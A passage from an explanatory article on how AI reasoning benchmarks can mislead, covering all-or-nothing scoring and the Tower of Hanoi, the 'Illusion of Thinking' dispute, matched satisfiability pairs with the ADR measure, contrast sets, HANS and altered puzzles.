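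A later model's success can show that a previously unsolved item was sound. By September 2026, models had solved every Tier 4 problem except one written by Jay Pantone of Marquette University. GPT-6 Astra then solved it, so the earlier failures were not due to an impossible task or a wrong answer key. The model's score of 97.6% fits 40 correct answers on the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. QbitAI explains that a model can miss a problem in the scored run even though some other run has solved it.

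This proof holds only if the model worked the answer out, since a model that had memorized the answer key would "solve" an item even if the key were wrong. Memorization is a fair concern here because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, along with their solutions. However, GPT-5.4 Pro's results showed no sign of memorization. It solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the ones that Epoch had held back. Pantone also reported that Astra's solution was close to the intended one, whereas earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts.

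### How one mistake can become a zero

Some tests have correct items and a correct answer key, but their scoring rule makes a small weakness look like a total failure. This happens when an answer has many steps and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

The Tower of Hanoi is a good example. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of N disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, the chance of a perfect solution is:

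P(N) = p^(2^N − 1)

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 1.7% | 66% |

If a model's accuracy per move stays the same, each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly squares its chance of solving the puzzle, because the number of moves doubles and goes up by one. A model that solves 90% of puzzles at some size will solve about 81% with one more disk, then 66%, 43%, 18%, 3% and 0.1% as further disks are added. On a graph, the model seems to suddenly lose the ability to solve the puzzle, even though its method hasn't changed.

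The formula also gives the number of moves a model can make before its chance of a perfect run falls to 50%, which is ln(0.5)/ln(p). At 99% accuracy that is 69 moves, and at 99.9% it is 693. A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can therefore make about ten times as many moves, but it can solve puzzles with only three or four more disks, so measuring progress by the number of disks makes a large improvement look small.

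The way a test is scored can make abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Larger versions of GPT-3 seemed to acquire multi-digit arithmetic all at once when the researchers counted only fully correct answers. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement was smooth.

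All-or-nothing scoring is a fair measure of whether a model can deliver a complete solution, but a poor one of the limits of its reasoning ability. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. This isn't always appropriate, because a plan with one illegal move may be useless to the person who asked for it.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), published by Apple researchers in June, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size can grow step by step. These models are trained to write out a long reasoning trace before answering. Many readers took the results as proof that the models don't really reason.

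| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg | 2^N − 1 | From 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line with one gap | (N + 1)² − 1 | N = 4 (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents over a river | 11 for N = 3 | N = 3 (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks into a given stack | Grows roughly in line with N | By 30 blocks |

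In River Crossing, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues tested models including OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and compared the last two with versions that answer without long reasoning. They collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator.

Models without long reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and on large ones the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer traces, but near the point of collapse they wrote shorter ones, although they had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had a fundamental limit.

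Within days, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test was at fault. Lawsen's first objection was that a full list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi might not fit into the model's output, and that a model may stop early for that reason. In an informal replication on Twitter, one model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

The next objection was that some River Crossing items had no solution, yet models scored zero for failing them. The original test included items with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, and no sequence of crossings works for more than five pairs in a boat that size.

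Lawsen also asked the models to write a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, rather than list all 32,767 moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens.

### How good are the objections?

Lawsen's comment is a weak source in some respects. Claude Opus did most of the writing, and Lawsen later described the episode in an essay called *When Your Joke Paper Goes Viral*. The comment gives no exact figures for the test with programs, and Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for a firm statistical result.

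It also contained a mistake that affected its main argument. The first version assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step of its reasoning, which would use up 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, very close to the observed collapse. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. The corrected version assumes the model writes one list at about ten tokens a move, which raises the limit to 12 or 13 disks. A solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens.

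After the correction, the output limit no longer explains the collapse at seven or eight disks. Lawsen then suggested that the models ended their answers early because they misjudged how much room they had. That may have happened in some runs, but it would not explain wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models typically made their first mistake at around move 40 of 255 for eight disks and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 for ten. The team also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks.

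The objection to River Crossing was correct. In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues kept only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They pointed out that accuracy had mostly collapsed at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings. They kept their main claims in the version published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025.

The success with programs is evidence that the models knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, but not that they could carry the method out. They had also probably seen the program many times, since it is a textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants software to do the integrals in a mathematics exam. Whether that is cheating depends on what the exam is for. Letting a model write a program is reasonable when testing whether it can get disks moved, but not when testing how reliably it follows a long procedure.

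The program test and Apple's own experiment with the algorithm are more compatible than the dispute suggests. If the models already knew the method, being told it wouldn't help. They would still have to produce 255 moves without a mistake, and they would fail at about the same puzzle size, as they did.

### Does removing randomness rule out small mistakes?

Critics had also pointed to accumulating mistakes. A language model normally picks each token at random, favoring likelier ones, so over a long answer it will eventually pick a bad one. Shojaee and colleagues tested this explanation by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. The collapse still occurred, so they concluded that sampling was not the main cause.

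That conclusion is right about sampling, but mistakes can still accumulate at temperature zero, because a model makes one whenever its most probable token is wrong. The formula for the Tower of Hanoi depends on how often moves are wrong, regardless of the cause.

The Tower of Hanoi test was also bound to show a sudden drop in accuracy for any model that eventually fails. There is only one puzzle for each number of disks, and its prompt is always the same. Without random sampling, a model gives essentially the same answer every time, so its accuracy at each size is either 100% or 0%.

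DeepSeek-R1's results with sampling fit the formula well. It solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks. One more disk should square that figure, giving 3.3%, or less than one success in 25 attempts. Shojaee and colleagues report that the model collapsed at nine disks. A constant error rate of about 0.7% per move is therefore enough to explain the drop, without any special limit at that size.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits the formula less well. If its first mistake comes at around move 100, its error rate is roughly 1% per move, and the formula gives a success rate of 28% for seven disks and 8% for eight, close to where the collapse began. But the formula also gives 73% for five disks, where the model was nearly perfect, so its error rate must have been lower on small puzzles than on large ones.

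Shojaee and colleagues found it strange that the model sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten. Chance alone could produce this difference between single runs. With a 1% chance of error on each move, about 39% of runs contain a mistake in the first 50 moves and 37% have none in the first 100, whatever the number of disks. A gap that large between averages of 25 runs would be harder to attribute to chance, though not impossible.

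In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) also found that accuracy per step fell during a long task, even when models were given the knowledge and the plan they needed and only had to carry it out. Models were more likely to make a mistake when their earlier mistakes were still in the context. Larger models had this problem too, but reasoning before each answer reduced it. If mistakes lead to further mistakes, a perfect run becomes unlikely sooner than the simple formula predicts.

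The 2025 models failed to write out long Tower of Hanoi solutions reliably, and the output limit was not the reason. But this does not show that they had reached a limit on reasoning, because they knew the method, and a small chance of error on each move would produce the same accuracy curve over hundreds of moves.

### The shorter puzzles

Small mistakes explain the failures on the other puzzles much less well. To get fewer than one success in 25 on an 11-move River Crossing, a model would have to get about a quarter of its moves wrong. For a 24-move Checker Jumping puzzle, it would be about one in eight. Both rates are far higher than the error rates of around 1% on the Tower of Hanoi, and neither answer is long. Apple's reply is right about these puzzles, where the models had trouble finding legal moves that led to the goal.

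Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made a mistake as early as the fourth crossing in the River Crossing puzzle with three pairs. In one reasoning trace for the easier puzzle with two pairs, it had to restate the rule about actors and agents before it could start, then raised what Shojaee and colleagues mark as a false alarm about a legal first crossing. It may therefore have struggled partly because it misunderstood the rule. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had also seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training.

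In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication with solvable puzzles, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that reasoning models easily solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs but still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. This looks contradictory, but River Crossing with more than five pairs needs a boat with at least four seats, and four seats make the puzzle easy. Two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and this repeats until everyone is over. Every actor is always with their own agent, so the restriction on who can be together never matters. A puzzle with 100 pairs then takes 197 crossings but almost no planning.

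Three pairs in a two-seat boat can therefore be harder than 100 pairs in a four-seat boat. Shojaee and colleagues had a good reason not to add the larger boats, which would have tested something else. Still, the original graph combined a real failure at three pairs with zeros from six pairs upwards that are not evidence about the models.

The result at 24 moves in Checker Jumping still counts as a failure, but the experiment that gave models the algorithm is weaker than it looks. Shojaee and colleagues wrote that the model only had to carry out the prescribed steps. That is true for the Tower of Hanoi, but the algorithm they provided for Checker Jumping tries each possible move in turn and backs up when it gets stuck, so the model still had to search for the solution. A direct recipe solves the puzzle with four checkers of each color in 24 moves by moving one red checker, then two blue, three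 red, four blue, four red, four blue, three red, two blue and one red. Giving the models this recipe would better test whether they can follow instructions.

The Blocks World results are the hardest to interpret. According to Lawsen, the original prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than any solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one. The prompt in the revised paper asks only for a sequence of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved the four-block puzzle in 44.1% of attempts with sampling and in none at temperature zero. The puzzle takes only seven moves, so R1 was making far more mistakes per move than on the Tower of Hanoi. But R1 solved it in some sampled attempts, so its failure at temperature zero was not due to inability.

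The shrinking reasoning traces are a separate finding that neither the unsolvable items nor the scoring rule explains. The traces also shrank at puzzle sizes where solutions existed, and the simulator played no part in counting tokens. A model that writes less as a puzzle gets harder may be unable to continue, or it may have learned in training to avoid very long answers. In the second case, different training or a different prompt could change the result. Shojaee and colleagues found the effect strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is some reason to doubt that it reflects one limit common to all reasoning models.

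## How do matched pairs separate solving from guessing?

A Tower of Hanoi puzzle gets harder only by getting longer, so a limit on reasoning is hard to tell apart from small mistakes that add up. Boolean satisfiability doesn't have this drawback. The task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true.

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, presented such problems as food orders. Suppose three people share an order from a menu of soup, rice and pie, and each is content if at least one of three wishes comes true. Ana wants soup, rice or pie. Ben wants no soup, or rice, or no pie. Cleo wants no soup, or no rice, or pie. As a formula:

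(S or R or P) and (not S or R or not P) and (not S or not R or P)

Each bracket is a clause, and each of its three entries is a literal. Problems with three literals per clause are called 3-SAT. Eight orders are possible, and each clause rules out one of them. Ana objects only to ordering nothing, Ben only to soup and pie without rice, and Cleo only to soup and rice without pie. The other five orders please everyone, so the formula is satisfiable. If five more people each objected to a different one of those five orders, no order would please everyone and the formula would be unsatisfiable.

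One working assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable. To prove that a formula with n variables is unsatisfiable, a solver has to rule out all 2^n assignments.

### Where random formulas are hardest

Each random clause rules out an eighth of all assignments, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2^n × (7/8)^m working assignments on average. With few clauses per variable, many assignments work, and almost any sensible series of choices leads to one. With many clauses per variable, contradictions appear after a few choices, so a solver can quickly rule out large groups of assignments. At intermediate ratios, few or no assignments work, and a bad early choice may not cause a contradiction until much later.

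Large random formulas switch from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable at about 4.26 clauses per variable. The average above would put the switch at 5.19, but a few formulas with huge numbers of solutions raise it. Solvers need the most steps near 4.26, so with 75 variables, a formula with 400 clauses is usually easier than one with 320. Unlike in the Tower of Hanoi, difficulty doesn't simply increase with length.

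Many computer scientists had assumed that any method for 3-SAT must take exponential time in the worst case. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) discusses two AI-based proofs that this is false, but the new algorithms have no practical use. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that even an improved version of one of them would be faster than the best existing methods only for formulas with more than about 2^8,600,000,000 variables.

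### Does accuracy depend on the number of solutions?

Hazra and colleagues tested five models on about 5,000 random formulas with at most ten variables. In the main version of the task, a model had to give a working assignment or report that none existed. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 did well on formulas far from the threshold, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near it. Worked examples in the prompt didn't help. DeepSeek R1 also did worse near the threshold, but it was still more accurate there than the other four were on easy formulas.

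Hazra and colleagues then compared accuracy on the satisfiable formulas with the share of assignments that satisfy each formula, which is five in eight for the shared order. The four models other than R1 did better when this share was higher, both near the threshold and away from it. R1 did about equally well whatever the share.

This difference is evidence of how the models find their answers. A model that picked an assignment at random would succeed five times in eight on the shared order, but only once in 1,024 on a ten-variable formula with a single solution. A model that made plausible choices one after another and never revised them would do better, but it would still need luck, and more of it when fewer assignments work. A systematic search that runs to the end will find a solution whether there is one or several hundred. R1's results look like those of a systematic search, while the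 other models seem to have made choices that often happened to work.

The evidence has some weak points. Formulas with few solutions also tend to have more variables or more clauses, and splitting the formulas into two regions only partly corrects for this. The threshold is also blurred in formulas this small, and a computer can try all 1,024 assignments in an instant. R1 sometimes stopped before it had finished searching, so it was not a reliable solver.

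The older models' recovery above the threshold is also ambiguous. Those formulas are longer, so length alone can't explain the failures near the threshold. But almost all formulas with very many clauses are unsatisfiable, so a model could do well on them by reporting "no solution" whenever the list of clauses is long. Hazra and colleagues suspect the models used such cues.

### Seventy pairs at each size

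Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested 12 models on random 75-variable formulas, with 320 formulas at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5 clauses per variable. As the density rose, the share of satisfiable formulas fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero, but most of the models kept answering "satisfiable" at about the same high rate. Their accuracy fell from close to 100% at the lowest density to close to zero at densities of 5.0 and above.

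Accuracy fell because the correct answer changed while the models' answers stayed nearly the same. On a graph, this drop could look like a collapse in reasoning at the point where the problems become hard. Only GPT-5's rate of "satisfiable" answers fell roughly as it should have, though more gradually.

Zhang and colleagues therefore built matched pairs of nearly identical formulas with opposite correct answers. They started with unsatisfiable formulas at 3.5 to 4.0 clauses per variable, a range where most random formulas are satisfiable. They looked for one small edit that would make each formula satisfiable, first trying to reverse a literal, such as changing "soup" to "no soup". If that failed, they tried replacing a literal with a different variable, and if that also failed, they tried deleting a clause. They confirmed the answer for every formula with the MiniSat solver. This gave them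 70 pairs for each number of variables.

The shared order with all eight people is a small example. No order satisfies everyone, because each person objects to a different one. If Ana's "soup" becomes "no soup", she no longer objects to an empty order, so that order now satisfies everyone. She objects instead to soup on its own, which someone else had already ruled out.

A rule based on length or on clauses per variable will almost always give both members of a pair the same answer, so it will get one of them wrong. Because the pairs have low density, a model that has learned to associate few clauses with "satisfiable" would also misclassify every unsatisfiable member.

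The edit also makes the pairs unusually demanding. Any assignment that satisfies the edited formula must violate the original version of the edited clause, because otherwise it would also satisfy the original formula, which is unsatisfiable. The original formula therefore always has an assignment that satisfies every clause but one. A model that finds this assignment and overlooks the one violated clause in a hundred will answer "satisfiable", so careless checking can look like response bias.

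### Scoring the pairs

Zhang and colleagues' measure, the Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR), is the share of pairs in which a model gets both members right. If r_S is the model's accuracy on the satisfiable members and r_U its accuracy on the unsatisfiable ones, then:

max(0, r_S + r_U − 1) ≤ ADR ≤ min(r_S, r_U) ≤ (r_S + r_U) / 2

The last term is ordinary accuracy. For example, a model that is right on 90% of the satisfiable members and 30% of the unsatisfiable ones has an accuracy of 60%. Its ADR is at most 30%. It is also at least 20%, because mistakes on 10% of the satisfiable members and 70% of the unsatisfiable ones can affect at most 80% of the pairs.

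| The model | Right on satisfiable | Right on unsatisfiable | Accuracy | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "satisfiable" | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Answers "satisfiable" at random 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Flips a fair coin for each item | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gives both members the same answer, "satisfiable" for half the pairs | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Solves every item | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

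The first four models have the same accuracy but behave differently. A model that answers "satisfiable" with probability q, whatever the formula, has an ADR of q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25 and falls as the model's bias toward either answer grows.

From 25 variables upward, every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy of around 0.5, and ADR was often below 0.2. This suggests response bias rather than random guessing, which would give an ADR of about 0.25. A single score below 0.2 is weak evidence, because random guessing on 70 pairs would produce one about one time in seven. Several models are much less likely to score that low at several problem sizes by chance.

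A low ADR can result from following a surface cue as well as from response bias, as the fourth row of the table shows. A model that follows a surface cue may give both members of each pair the same answer without preferring either answer overall. Its accuracy would then be 50% on each kind of item, the same as a coin-flipper's. ADR can distinguish this model from a coin-flipper, but the measure that Hasan and colleagues used for probability words, the lower of the two accuracies, could not. Distinguishing a surface cue from a constant answer, such as GPT-4o mini gave on parts of CounterBench, requires looking at r_S and r_U separately. Bias is the more likely explanation for most of Zhang and colleagues' models, which had already shown a strong preference for "satisfiable" on the random formulas.

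A gap between accuracy and ADR can also arise without a shortcut, because ADR requires both answers in a pair to be correct. On a set of graph-coloring problems, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.77 and an ADR of 0.60, which Zhang and colleagues present as a case of accuracy overstating reasoning. But a model that gets each item right 77% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will get both members of a pair right about 59% of the time, so this gap isn't a sign of a shortcut.

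### GPT-5 at 25 and 50 variables

GPT-5's ADR on the 3-SAT pairs was 0.79 at 25 variables, far above what any mixture of bias and guessing could produce. That score means it solved 72% of the pairs if it guessed with even odds on each item in the rest, or 79% if it gave the same answer to every item in the rest.

GPT-5's ADR at 50 variables was 0.35, but only about 20% of the runs finished before the time limit, and Zhang and colleagues left the result out of their graph. If unfinished runs had counted as wrong, the ADR could not have been higher than about 0.20, so the 0.35 must cover only the finished pairs, of which there were at most about 14. Five correct pairs out of 14 would give a 95% confidence interval from roughly 13% to 65%, and the formulas that GPT-5 finished may not have been typical. GPT-5 couldn't answer reliably at this size within the time limit, but we don't know how well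 it would have done with more time.

Zhang and colleagues also made pairs with two literals per clause (2-SAT). Each clause works as an if-then statement, since "soup or rice" means that an order without soup must include rice. A solver can follow these statements from one to the next, in time proportional to the length of the formula. GPT-5 kept a high ADR up to 50 variables, so the number of variables can't by itself explain its trouble with 3-SAT. The comparison isn't perfect, because 2-SAT formulas become unsatisfiable at about one clause per variable, so they are probably much shorter than the 3-SAT formulas.

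Claude Opus 4, by contrast, got almost no 2-SAT pairs right beyond ten variables, mostly because it called unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable. Its failures on 3-SAT therefore can't all be due to the difficulty of search.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues translated the 3-SAT pairs into vertex cover problems, which ask whether a limited number of points in a network can touch every link. The translation keeps the correct answer the same, but GPT-5's ADR at 25 variables fell from 0.79 to about 0.27. GPT-5 may have relied on the familiar form of a logical formula, or the new problem may have been too large for it. The standard translation turns 25 variables and 100 clauses into a network with 350 points and 625 links.

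Across all the models, 75.3% of the answers were the same in both forms. This may be a sign of stable decision rules, as Zhang and colleagues interpret it, but a model that always answered "yes" would give the same answer in both forms 100% of the time.

### Checking the proposed assignment

A model can easily guess that a formula is satisfiable, but it is unlikely to guess an assignment that satisfies it. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether 2-SAT formulas were satisfiable and, if so, for a satisfying assignment. In one family of formulas, some variables were free, and each of the others had to equal a free variable or its negation. Each requirement takes two clauses, and a random assignment meets it half the time, so it satisfies a ten-clause formula about once in 32 attempts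 and a 50-clause formula about once in 33 million.

Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered "satisfiable" on 93–100% of these formulas, depending on their length. Its assignments satisfied 1.7% of the ten-clause formulas and none of the longer ones, no better than random assignments. It also answered "satisfiable" on 88.3% of the unsatisfiable formulas in the study, so its high accuracy on the satisfiable ones evidently came from a bias toward that answer.

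OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B answered "satisfiable" for every 50-clause formula in the same family but gave a working assignment for only 8.3% of them. Lucky guesses, at odds of one in 33 million, can't explain that 8.3%, so the model must have solved some of the formulas. Its other correct answers weren't necessarily guesses either, because it may have reasoned soundly about whether a solution existed and then made a mistake in writing out the values.

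Zhang and colleagues found that models with a higher ADR also tended to produce valid assignments. A stricter test would count a pair as correct only if the model gave a valid assignment for the satisfiable member and answered "unsatisfiable" for the other. A model that guessed at random would then score close to zero instead of 0.25.

Even then, a model could score well without a full solution by searching for a while and answering "unsatisfiable" whenever it found nothing. Some solvers can write out a proof of unsatisfiability that another program can check, and a test could ask models for the same. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Es-sebbani and colleagues required such a proof.

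### Contrast sets

Before these studies, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommended in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that the makers of a data set edit some of its items in small ways that usually change the correct answer. For example, one item pairs two photographs with the statement that two similarly colored dogs are face to face in one of them. Changing "two" to "three" makes the statement false and changes almost nothing else. Gardner and colleagues edited items this way in ten data sets, and the models of the time scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals.

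Gardner and colleagues also proposed a measure called contrast consistency, which counts a set as correct only if the model gets every item in it right. ADR is the same measure for sets of two. Larger sets are harder to pass by luck, since random guessing gets both of two yes/no items right 25% of the time but all of four only about 6%.

They advised people to write the edits by hand, because a program that could reliably change the correct answer would usually have to be able to do the task already. MiniSat can already solve satisfiability problems and quickly check whether an edit has changed the answer, so Zhang and colleagues could produce hundreds of pairs automatically. Researchers use the same idea when they alter well-known puzzles so that the familiar answer becomes wrong.

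### Newer models

The 10% accuracy that Hazra and colleagues found near the threshold is out of date for leading models. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes GPT-5 and o3 each using systematic search to solve a formula with 12 variables and 52 clauses (4.33 clauses per variable), but this is only one formula. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, on satisfiability and eight other kinds of puzzle, accepting only fully valid solutions. Accuracy was high on simple puzzles but fell sharply beyond a difficulty level that varied by kind of puzzle.

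In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) trained models to call solver programs and found that this substantially improved their results on logic tasks. But a score means something different if the model can call a solver. When Hazra and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo translate the food orders into formulas for a solver, its accuracy rose to nearly 100%, although the solver did all the searching. None of the newer results come from matched pairs, so they don't show how the models respond when a single literal changes.

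### What a low pair score leaves open

Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". They can show that a model doesn't follow the right rule, but they can't confirm that it does, because no set includes every possible edit. An ADR near zero shows only that a model wasn't solving the items under the test conditions, and the model might still have been able to solve them under other conditions.

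*The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, 2026) offers some evidence that a model could have solved problems it got wrong. Llama3-70B called most of a set of unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable, with an accuracy of 13.3%. It scored 10.0% when simply asked to try again carefully, but 85.0% when told to split the problem into cases, follow the consequences of each and look for contradictions.

If the model reached those answers by reasoning, its original failures were not due to inability. But Sourav and Balwani reran only unsatisfiable formulas, which they had selected using a solver's answers. A prompt that only made the model more inclined to say "unsatisfiable" would also have raised the score. The model's reasoning traces did contain more searching for contradictions after the change, which is some evidence of real improvement. A better check would be to run the same prompt on a satisfiable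 partner for each formula, because a model that had only switched its bias would get the partners wrong.

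## What do a model's wrong answers reveal?

A low score on matched pairs shows only that a model isn't solving the items. Its wrong answers often show what it is doing instead. To test for a suspected shortcut, a researcher can write down in advance which wrong answer the shortcut would produce on each item, then count how many of the model's errors match. Pfungst did this when he made the horse Hans answer 14 to the sum of 3 and 4.

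If a model can't do a task, its errors should be spread across the wrong options, apart from general habits such as favoring option C. A shortcut that fails should instead produce the same kind of error repeatedly, sometimes often enough to push the score below chance.

Suppose a test has 100 word problems with four options each, and we suspect that a model takes the shortcut of adding up every number in the question. The test's makers choose problems where this gives a wrong answer and include that answer among the options. The table shows how many of each kind of answer we should expect.

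| The model | Correct answer | Sum of all the numbers | Other two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses on every item | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Adds on 80 items, guesses on 20 | 5 | 85 | 10 |
| Solves 70 items, adds on 30 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Solves 60 items, guesses on 40 | 70 | 10 | 20 |

A third of the guesser's errors match the prediction, compared with 89% for the model that mostly adds. The last two models score the same, but all of one model's errors match the prediction and only a third of the other's do. So the test can detect a shortcut even in a model that scores well above chance.

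Researchers have to predict which wrong answers a shortcut would produce before they look at the model's errors, because people can find a pattern in almost any set of errors. On a four-option question, random errors would fall on each wrong option one-third of the time, but that isn't always the right baseline, since some wrong options attract more errors for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. A good check is to change the item so that the shortcut leads to a different answer while the correct answer stays the same. If the model is using the shortcut, its errors should change too.

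A yes/no item has only one wrong answer, so every error would match the predicted answer. The prediction then has to be about which items the model will get wrong.

### HANS

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) predicted which errors a shortcut would cause in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models assume a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This shortcut correctly takes "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" to imply "Tourists helped the lawyer", but wrongly takes "The doctors visited the lawyer" to imply "The lawyer visited the doctors".

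The tests also covered two narrower versions of the word-overlap shortcut. Under the first, a sentence implies any unbroken run of its words, so "The senator near the lawyer danced" would imply "The lawyer danced". Under the second, a sentence implies any complete clause inside it, even one that follows "if". The usual training data gave models little reason to avoid such rules, since it had 2,158 examples that fit the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it.

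The resulting test set is called HANS, like the horse. For each of the three shortcuts, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 examples from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that made sense in either order, so that a model couldn't rely on plausibility.

All four models tested, including BERT, did well on the standard test. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the right answer. When the shortcut gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although random guessing would have scored 50%.

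A model that always answered "it follows" would get the same scores on HANS, because every item has the overlap. But it would do badly on the standard test, which has three possible answers. Together, the two results suggest a shortcut rather than a constant answer.

It is less clear whether BERT also lacked the ability. It scored 0% when the subject and object were swapped, yet other work had found it good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data reduced the errors, but this may have taught the models something new rather than brought out an ability they already had. These results come from systems from 2019 and earlier, but researchers still use the method.

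### Failing the easy version

Famous puzzles are useful for predicting errors, because a model that has memorized a puzzle has usually memorized its answer too. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles". A model that relies on memory should answer an unpuzzle with the solution to the original.

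One of the puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. When two chameleons of different colors meet, both turn into the third color. The question is whether they can all end up the same color, and they can't. Each meeting takes one chameleon from each of two colors and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colors stays the same or changes by three. For all the chameleons to match, the other two colors must both be at zero, which makes the difference between them zero. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and none of them can reach zero in steps of three.

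The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The purple and yellow ones can now pair off, and everyone ends up maroon.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Unpuzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

All ten models in the study did worse on the unpuzzles. Human annotators read the solutions and looked for material that belonged to the original puzzle. GPT-4o got 78 unpuzzles wrong, and 63 of its wrong solutions contained such material. Of these, 31 were almost exactly the original solution. For o1, 32 of 39 wrong solutions contained material from the original puzzle, and 22 were almost exactly the original solution.

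If a task were beyond a model's ability, the model should fail the harder version at least as often as the easier one. If it fails the easier version more often, something other than difficulty must be causing the failures. But this doesn't prove that the model can solve the easier version, because it may have recalled the answer to the harder one without being able to work out either.

Malek and colleagues therefore rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with a new setting and the same logic. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet. All nine models tested did better on these versions than on the unpuzzles, with GPT-4o rising from 33% to 52% and o1 from 50% to 59%. So on at least some items, the models could do the reasoning, but the familiar wording led them to wrong answers.

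Memory of the original wording doesn't explain everything, though. The gain for o1 was about six questions, and o1 still missed 41% of the questions whose answers should have been obvious. Some of the rewritten questions may have been unclear, since o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the first drafts. o3 also showed no reversal on these 64 items, solving 75% of the unpuzzles and 73% of the puzzles.

### Riddles with the trick removed

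Malek and colleagues didn't test people, who might fall for unpuzzles too. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, gave 30 riddles and 30 altered versions to nine models and 100 people. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

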